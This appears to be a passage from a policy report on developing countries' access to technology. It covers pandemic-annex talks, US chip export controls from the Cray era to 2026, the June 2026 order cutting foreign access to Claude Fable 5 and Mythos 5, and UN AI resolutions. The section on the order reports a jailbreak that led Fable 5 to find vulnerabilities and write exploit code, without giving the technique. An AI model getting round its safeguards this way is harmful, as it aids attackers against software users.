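The latest round ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex. Delegates reported "significant progress" on access and benefits and plan further rounds in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They hope to finish before WHO's member states meet in May 2027. A fast-moving Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026 added urgency but, like H1N1 in 2009, did not produce a deal.

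### What gave the demand its force

Indonesia's refusal gave it leverage because WHO's laboratories could not get current Indonesian viruses from anyone else and regularly needed new samples as the virus changed. Indonesia could stop the shipments with little effort and without allies. A developing country that wanted a similar bargain over AI would need something that the chip-producing coalition could not easily get elsewhere.

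Other developing countries then turned one government's refusal into a joint demand, and they have been more united on it than on export controls. India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa all belong to the Group for Equity, but none of them sponsored China's UN resolutions on peaceful technology. One likely reason is that the health demand is for something specific they could use, and supporting it does not mean siding with China against Washington.

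Developing countries' leverage has weakened since 2007. A country can withhold a virus sample until the other side signs an agreement, but anyone can copy a genetic sequence once it is public. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan addressed this problem at the opening of the November round, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. This is a good argument in normal times, but in a pandemic companies would probably use whatever sequence they could find.

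For this reason the developing countries insist on setting terms before they give access. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser at the Third World Network, told NPR that if WHO has to pursue a company for a contract five years later, the company "can just say no".

James Love, KEI's director, proposes leaving the data open and requiring companies to sign a benefit-sharing contract before they can sell the resulting product. This would protect research, and leverage would come from controlling access to the market instead of the data. But the most valuable markets are in rich countries, and their governments would have to be willing to keep a vaccine from their own citizens in a pandemic because its maker had not signed, which is hard to imagine.

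The United States could weaken the developing countries' position further. It has left WHO and is offering individual governments health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of Geneva's Graduate Institute compared these deals to termites in a house still being built. A poor country may reasonably prefer aid now to a share of vaccines in a future pandemic, but each country that accepts leaves the others with less to bargain with.

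## American limits on chip exports, from supercomputers to AI processors

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers needed more than 150 hours. The machine could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes, and American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. AI chips raised much the same problem 40 years later. Both times the United States was willing to sell only limited amounts of computing power, under conditions, and most buyers negotiated with it individually.

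### The Cray computers

The Indian and American governments argued over safeguards for about a year. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspect it without notice, but India rejected these demands, saying they infringed its sovereignty. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both. India had some leverage because it could also buy from Japan, although the American and Japanese governments had agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale.

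India wanted the XMP-24, a two-processor computer made by the American company Cray. In October 1987 the United States agreed to license a $20 million sale of the XMP-14, which had only one processor. India was the first developing country allowed to buy that model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

A member of India's upper house asked why the country was buying the Cray XMP-14, an inferior machine. The government answered that Washington did not consider the larger XMP-24 "releasable", and that the XMP-14 used identical processors and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). But India had first asked for the XMP-24, so the claim about its needs was probably meant to save face.

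The XMP-14 went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994. The United States barred its use in space and nuclear research, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian newspaper report that the centre turned away scientists who wanted to run calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray took the refusals as evidence that the safeguards worked, while the Indian press complained of "American highhandedness".

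A second sale failed after Cray had built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials spent two years disputing how to keep the computer from helping India make nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew in December 1992, and Cray could not find another buyer for the ageing machine. The United States also refused Cray a licence in 1989 to sell a supercomputer to the Technion, an Israeli university, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

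Meanwhile, in 1988, India's government had set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and given it three years and 300 million rupees to build the country's own supercomputer. The centre had a prototype, called Param, by 1990 (SPRAT's *PARAM*). Param linked up to 256 small, easily bought computers and cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. By 1993 the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the computer meant for Bangalore, though still far behind Cray's best, and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany had bought one.

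The failed Bangalore sale cannot have caused India's decision, because the centre was already four years old when that deal collapsed. The refusal to sell the XMP-24 fits the dates much better, and it probably made Indian politicians more willing to pay for Param. But India did eventually get a Cray, so building Param was not its only option. Linking cheap processors was also becoming a practical way to build fast computers, with or without export controls, and this made Param affordable.

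People at the time disagreed about whether the policy had worked. Gary Milhollin, who ran an American group opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought that forcing India to develop its own computer, Param, vindicated it. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell them an assault rifle. Cray replied that the United States had created a competitor. The United States had also lost control over how the computer was used, since India could run Param for its nuclear programme without anyone's permission.

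### Three groups of countries

By the 1990s, American rules for computer exports sorted countries into tiers. The Biden administration applied a similar system to AI in its last days, releasing the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and Britain | No limit |
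| Middle | About 150 countries, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states | Limited |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Almost none |

The top group had no member of the Non-Aligned Movement, but the middle group included Israel, Switzerland and Poland as well as developing countries. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, some of the poorest countries, such as Haiti and Somalia, were in the bottom group because they were under arms embargoes.

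The rule gave buyers in the middle group four ways to get chips:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could import up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, and these did not count against its country's cap.

- **The country cap.** Other buyers needed licences and shared a national total of about 50,000 chips through 2027. A government could double this to 100,000 by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

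- **Trusted national companies.** A company from the middle group could apply to become a "National Verified End User". It could then build up to 320,000 chips in one country by the end of 2027. It needed a new authorisation for each country.

- **Trusted companies from the top group.** A company such as Microsoft could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in the top group and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home.

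Chips that came through the two trusted-company routes did not count against the country cap, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. The cap therefore restricted a country much less than it appeared to if the country could attract a large American cloud company or had a strong cloud company of its own.

But trusted status was hard to get. Applicants had to meet 19 requirements on matters such as cybersecurity, staff vetting and the disposal of old chips, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. A middle-group company also had to show that it was reducing its reliance on Chinese suppliers, and four American government departments reviewed its application. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that companies would have to account for their chips twice a year and that BIS could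 inspect them on site. India had rejected a similar condition in 1986, when it refused surprise inspections of its Cray.

Large American companies already had the lawyers and security systems for this. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, doubted that a small cloud company in Nepal would get through the process, and asked whether it should be building an AI data centre at all. Many governments would call that question patronising, but some of them were considering spending billions on data centres with few obvious customers.

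The Diffusion Rule also introduced export controls on model weights, a model's trained parameters. Exporting a closed model's weights would require a licence if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million and said no system had yet reached the threshold. The rule controlled copies of a model, whereas the June 2026 order stopped foreigners from using two Claude models at all.

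### What a cap of 50,000 chips allowed

BIS set the country cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence think tank, works through the conversion:

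- 990 × 16 = 15,840 units for each H100
- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 49,900 H100s.

The think tank also suggested a different reading of the formula that halves the answer to about 25,000. But the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 50,000, so BIS almost certainly intended the higher number.

India could import no more than 50,000 H100 chips through the end of 2027, unless it signed an agreement with Washington or its companies won trusted status. It was planning a supercomputer with 10,000 AI chips, which would have used a fifth of that cap if they were H100s. The full 50,000 would have cost about $1.25 billion, by CSIS's estimate, and would have been twice the number of chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which were also older and weaker. An Indian company could have trained a good model with 50,000 H100s, but it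 could not have kept up with the leading American companies, because Elon Musk had just announced a single cluster of 100,000.

CSIS argued that the cap would shrink over time, since 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. This is slightly misleading, because the smaller number of chips does the same amount of computing. A fixed amount of computing would still leave India further behind each year, because companies in the top group could buy as many of the new chips as they liked.

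The cap would have mattered much more to Malaysia. Data centres there and on the Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s in the first ten months of 2026, seven times the two countries' standard caps combined. Some of this capacity could have come through the trusted-company routes, but probably not the part intended for Chinese customers.

### The arguments for and against the Diffusion Rule

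The White House said that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions, were small enough to need no licence. That is plausible, but the number of orders is a poor measure of computing power, because one large data centre can use more chips than hundreds of universities.

A better argument for the rule was that few countries had plans big enough to reach the cap. CSIS, a critic, reported that over three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in top-group countries. MP-IDSA, also a critic, conceded that most middle-group countries needed less computing than the rule allowed them.

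The main security argument was that restricted chips were reaching China despite existing controls. Traders were buying restricted Nvidia chips in countries without controls and re-exporting them to China, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. Goodrich pointed out that BIS had few enforcement staff and did not know where all the chips were. If large buyers everywhere had to apply for permission, BIS would at least have a record of them.

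The Diffusion Rule would probably have made smuggling harder, but nobody can measure by how much, because BIS never enforced it. Chinese companies could also get computing power without smuggling chips, by renting it from data centres abroad, which Heim said the rule did not address. The claim that the rule stopped diversion to China is therefore too strong.

Critics in India objected to the country's place in the middle group. Shekhar, who works for India's main software industry association, argued that this placement made no sense for a strategic partner of the United States. He accepted controls on countries that helped China evade the rules, if the United States had evidence against them, but opposed restricting about 150 countries on suspicion. MP-IDSA worried about India's supercomputer plans and thought the limits might push countries to develop their own chips.

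CSIS accepted that most middle-group countries were never going to lead in AI, but thought that telling them "you are not allowed to try" would cause resentment anyway. This explains why a rule that few countries would notice in practice could still offend many of them.

The Diffusion Rule eased controls on some middle-group countries. Since 2023, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and some Central Asian countries had needed a licence for every shipment of advanced chips. The rule exempted their small orders and gave their biggest companies a route to trusted status. CSIS expected the Emirates to welcome it. Malaysia, which had previously bought chips freely, stood to lose the most, so it and the Emirates had little reason to campaign together.

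### Why Washington abandoned it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and undermined relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and from American allies and partners.

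It is hard to say how much the middle group's complaints contributed. The companies had a lot of money at stake. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7 per cent limit there. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle group, so the complaints did not come only from developing countries. The new administration also preferred to trade access to chips for investment, which a fixed formula made difficult.

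The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, noting that it had "never been enforced" (BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)).

### The rules at the end of 2026

There are now no country caps, and the special export control on model weights is gone too. The main requirements are:

- **Licences by country.** About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced AI chips before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. The United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). India is not on the list.

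- **Limits on Chinese customers.** Data centres abroad need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Those that already do so must obtain it within 90 days of the rule taking effect.

- **Limits on chip designers.** If a designer is from outside Taiwan and a list of mostly allied countries, it can no longer qualify as "authorized". Unless it already has separate approval, the factory that makes its advanced chips needs a licence to deliver them.

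The last requirement makes it harder to repeat what India did with Param, a supercomputer it assembled from parts anyone could buy. A country that designs its own AI chip today still needs a company like TSMC to make it, and American rules also cover the factory.

The limit on Chinese customers may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to authorize controls on such rentals, apparently because it thought it could not impose them without one.

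### Deals with individual governments

The Gulf states gained most from the policy change. President Donald Trump visited the region the same week his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, and agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones they would get.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Each allowance was more than two and a half times the old Diffusion Rule's standard cap for a whole country, which was about 13,000 of these chips. However, the rule would have let both companies apply for even more as trusted companies.

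India also chose to negotiate. In February 2026 it agreed with the United States on a framework for a trade deal that promised more trade in AI chips. The same month it joined Pax Silica, a group the United States had started two months earlier to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also members. Pax Silica's declaration is a political commitment and does not guarantee anyone chips. In November the United States added Singapore to the licensing list despite its membership.

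Malaysia had less to offer and mostly complied. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the November rule and planned to tell 117 approved data-centre projects what it requires (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A week later, the second finance minister said, "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

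Complying probably cost Malaysia less than refusing would have. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and most of it depends on American chips. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that even a six-month disruption would reduce economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports an objection in Parliament to the parts of a trade agreement that commit Malaysia to align with American measures.

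However, the government could not easily enforce the rule. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres name their customers. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said that he had asked the United States for a list of buyers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Singapore had complained in November that American officials gave it little help with its own smuggling investigation.

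### Why the middle group did not act together

CSIS said in 2025 that some middle-group countries might form a bloc and develop AI systems good enough to make them less dependent on Washington. No such bloc has emerged. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months and never deprived anyone of chips, so the lack of a bloc is weak evidence that countries would tolerate strict caps for years. But the November 2026 rule is in force, and the countries it affects have also responded individually.

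One reason is that these countries want different things. The Emirates want the newest chips for their own companies, Malaysia wants to keep its data center tenants, and India wants recognition as a partner. The United States can satisfy any one of them without changing the rules for the others. The Diffusion Rule and its successors encouraged separate deals by offering better terms to governments that cooperated and to companies that passed American checks.

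Even critics tended to ask for a better deal. Shekhar suggested that the United States could offer India and Brazil computing infrastructure in return for cooperation on AI safety, data or tariffs. The Gulf states made a similar trade using investment, and such a deal depends on the buyer having something Washington wants.

The hypothetical government has much less to trade. The old cap of 50,000 chips would probably have been more than its half-built data centre needed, and an American cloud company could have met any remaining need. If the coalition proposed a stricter cap after an attack, this government would have good reason to object, but the wealthier states with enough influence to press the objection might already have negotiated their own exemptions.

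## The June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off every foreigner using its two newest Claude models. A country that loses access to new AI chips can keep running the ones it already has, but most users of a leading AI model have no copy to fall back on, because they use it over the internet, on the developer's servers.

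### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme, could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter barred access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening Simon Willison, a programmer, had a script send Fable 5 a message every minute or so. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records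 the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* supports this, noting that customers registered with little more than an email address and could easily disguise their location, and that no location filter could block a foreign engineer in the company's San Francisco office. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

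Older Claude models stayed online, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker one. The hypothetical government's banks and hospitals would probably have faced a weekend of disruption rather than a disaster. However, Washington needed only one American company to comply with the order, whereas enforcing its limits on chips depends on Malaysian customs officers and Singaporean police, who can be slow or unwilling.

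### What the government said its reason was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon; there had been no attack. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter did not explain which of these uses the models made possible, or why a rule about a few countries should apply to all foreigners.

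David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China would reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

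Some of these claims have much better support than others:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department sent the order | Anthropic, a US official and the letter Bloomberg published |
| A report from Amazon prompted it | Anthropic and press reports; Sacks spoke of a trusted partner |
| Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5 | Sacks |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic, from its own tests |
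| Government testers thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic |
| A group linked to China might have reached Mythos | Unnamed sources |

The official's confirmation appears in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The fourth claim matters most for judging the order. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among those that found the same flaws. If the tests are right, the order deprived Indian banks of a product but left attackers able to find those flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. But the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried about what someone could find with a better jailbreak, and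 Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually discover one that works broadly.

Foreign customers also had to wonder whether they were caught in a quarrel between Anthropic and the US government. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June OpenAI, a rival, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests that the quarrel was not the only reason for the order.

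### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which it can send without consulting the public first, to tell the company privately that it now needed a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says it was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls on model weights announced in January 2025 might have offered a clearer legal basis, but the Trump administration had abandoned them.

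The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under BIS regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. So if an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India.

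This rule fits employees who handle the model's weights. It fits customers badly, because they type a question and receive an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay gives several reasons to doubt that such an exchange "releases" any technology:

- BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology itself.

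- The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, and the rule leaves it out anyway.

- BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

The government could answer that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the replies. The essay argues that distillation resembles working back from object code, which the rule tolerates. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but to block all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch them.

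The deemed export rule isn't relevant to users abroad, for whom the question is whether remote use is an export at all. The House of Representatives evidently doubted that existing law covered it, because in January 2026 it passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework plausible. The case for the order, as Loveless sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered software and technology, and that if officials think foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the details later.

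On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company and Anthropic customer, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. A week later the government lifted the controls anyway. The weakness of the legal case for the order made no practical difference to customers abroad, because Anthropic had complied on the first evening while saying it disagreed.

### How access came back

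The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations. His letter, which Reddie quotes, also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. An Indian engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 before an Indian bank could.

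On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter set three conditions: Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

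Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and computing power for the tests.

Anthropic and Washington set all of these terms without foreign governments, none of which was promised notice before another shutdown. Mythos remained partly under American control after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the US government on access for its international Glasswing partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was back, but it did not name the foreign partners that had access.

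### Indian officials and companies respond

India had more at stake than most countries. It was Claude's second-largest market, after the United States, and had joined Project Glasswing weeks before the order. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services company, had just signed up for 50,000 Claude licences.

India's official response was restrained. An unnamed senior official said India would raise the loss of access diplomatically, according to *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026). The official expected the long-term damage to fall on Anthropic's revenues and left companies to make their own plans. In these remarks, the official sought renewed access without asking for a say in future decisions. India had shown similar priorities in 2008, when it accepted access to nuclear supplies before it had joined any supplier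 regime.

Indian companies were angrier, though they disagreed about how much they had lost. Neehar Pathare, who runs a cybersecurity company, said that without the models Indian firms would need weeks instead of hours to fix vulnerabilities. This seems exaggerated, since Mythos 5 was three days old and other capable models were still on sale. Pankit Desai of Sequretek, another cybersecurity company, thought that losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback. His larger objection was that foreign suppliers "can stop access at any point of time".

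Several business leaders called for sovereign AI, meaning systems that no foreign government can switch off. One proposal was a public fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). Each year's funding would be nearly five times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's existing AI programme.

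Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, doubted that money would be enough. In Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*, he estimated that just entering the race for the latest models would cost more than $100 billion, and noted that the chips are restricted too. He wanted Indian organisations to use smaller open-source models, both Indian and Chinese. A company can run such a model on its own computers, so an order like the one in June could not cut off its access. But India would still depend on China, a rival with which it has a border dispute, for new versions of the Chinese models.

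Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group, argued that India should concentrate on applications instead of building its own leading model, according to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*. Chandrasekaran had a commercial reason to prefer this, because his group's Tata Consultancy Services had just become Anthropic's partner. But building applications is also cheaper, and a company that designs its product to work with several models can survive the loss of one.

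### The comparison with 1974

In a Deccan Herald column, a director at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, called the order "déjà vu". The director recalled the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test and argued that each denial of technology had eventually pushed India to build its own.

The June order is more like the American decision to stop fuelling the Tarapur reactors than a refusal to sell something new. In both cases, a foreign government cut off something Indians were already using and gave security as the reason.

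The differences are larger. The nuclear suppliers were responding to something India had done, but India did nothing to prompt the 2026 order and, as the columnist acknowledged, was not an explicit target. The full-scope safeguards rule kept India out of most nuclear trade for 16 years, while the June order lasted 18 days. A group of governments agreed on the nuclear rules, but a single government issued the order.

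The order also treated American allies no better than India. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. In the nuclear disputes, most of Western Europe was on the suppliers' side. Washington can less easily dismiss a complaint as third-world politics when Germans and Indians share it, which may partly explain why the order ended so soon. After an attack, however, a coalition of chip-producing countries would probably exempt its own members, leaving developing countries to complain without European support.

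India's reaction is also a poor guide to how smaller countries would respond. India has a large software industry, a government AI programme and enough customers to affect Anthropic's revenues. A country with none of these could not plausibly threaten to build a replacement, and might care more about a promise of advance notice or a cheap backup model.

### What India's government did afterwards

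In the policy step most closely tied to the order, the Indian government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to identify gaps in the country's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Kumar was relaying an *Economic Times* report based on an unnamed source.

The spending is harder to attribute to the order, because most of it was already planned:

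- **The AI programme.** A second phase of the IndiaAI Mission, with more money, was already coming in January 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment*. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, which cites figures from August, still gave the original 2024 budget of about 104 billion rupees.

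- **Indian models.** Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* linked support for 12 projects to the June order in its headline, but the money came from the 2024 budget. In August the government announced that it had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The *Deccan Herald* column had already counted 20 in June.

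- **Chip manufacturing.** On 15 July the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for the second phase of a semiconductor programme, Mint's *Cabinet approves ₹1.27 trillion for Semiconductor Mission 2.0* reports. This is by far the largest sum, but Sahoo (2026), in *Finance Ministry Clears Outlay of Rs 1.25 lakh cr For Semiconductor Mission*, notes that the government had announced the programme in its previous budget.

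- **Computing power.** By August the government had ordered an AI system rated at 1.1 exaflops, or about a billion billion operations a second. A public purchase of this size usually takes many months to prepare, so it was probably under way before June. Counts of the AI chips available to the mission that month range from 38,000 to 58,000, too wide a spread to show whether buying sped up.

The order may have made these plans easier to defend in cabinet, but there is little evidence that it prompted any of them. India, for example, was already trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI.

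Some time after the order, the government unveiled three more Indian models. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and can run on a computer with no internet connection, so a ministry that installed it would not lose it to an American order. ZenteiQ, an Indian company, trained the other two on Google's chips in Google's cloud, so Washington could make the next versions much harder to train, though it could not switch off the finished models.

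## What developing countries ask for in United Nations talks on AI

After the June order, India could complain directly to Washington and spend more on its own models. Smaller countries have less to bargain with, and the United Nations matters more to them because each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reported that 128 delegations raised AI in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier.

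Few developing countries use these debates to argue against regulating AI. Several ask for international rules, and the United States is the firmest opponent of such rules. Developing countries object when a few governments write the rules alone, or when rules keep technology from poorer states. But their support for regulation is largely untested, because a speech in favour of "guardrails" does not commit a government to accepting a licensing requirement for its own data centre.

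### Two resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly adopted two broad, non-binding resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first in March, and China led the second in July.

The American resolution was mainly about making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". AGORA's *UN General Assembly Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists regulatory frameworks, human rights, data governance and help for countries that are behind among the resolution's subjects. The resolution's strictest passage calls on states not to use AI systems that are incompatible with human rights law.

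China's resolution was about helping developing countries build and use AI. The text of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) deals with the main demands as follows:

- **Access.** All states should have "equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI, but they should also respect intellectual property. Richer countries should transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so an owner can still refuse.

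- **Compute.** The resolution does not mention computing power. It asks for wider access to "infrastructure, knowledge and skills", mainly to improve internet connections.

- **Finance.** It encourages more funding and technical help, but it sets no target and creates no fund.

- **Export restrictions.** It does not mention these either. The closest it comes is a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" and a general concern that actions contrary to international law could hold back AI.

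More than 140 countries sponsored this resolution, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. China's resolutions on peaceful uses of technology, which openly criticise export restrictions, had fewer than 30 sponsors. This resolution's softer wording probably explains much of the difference.

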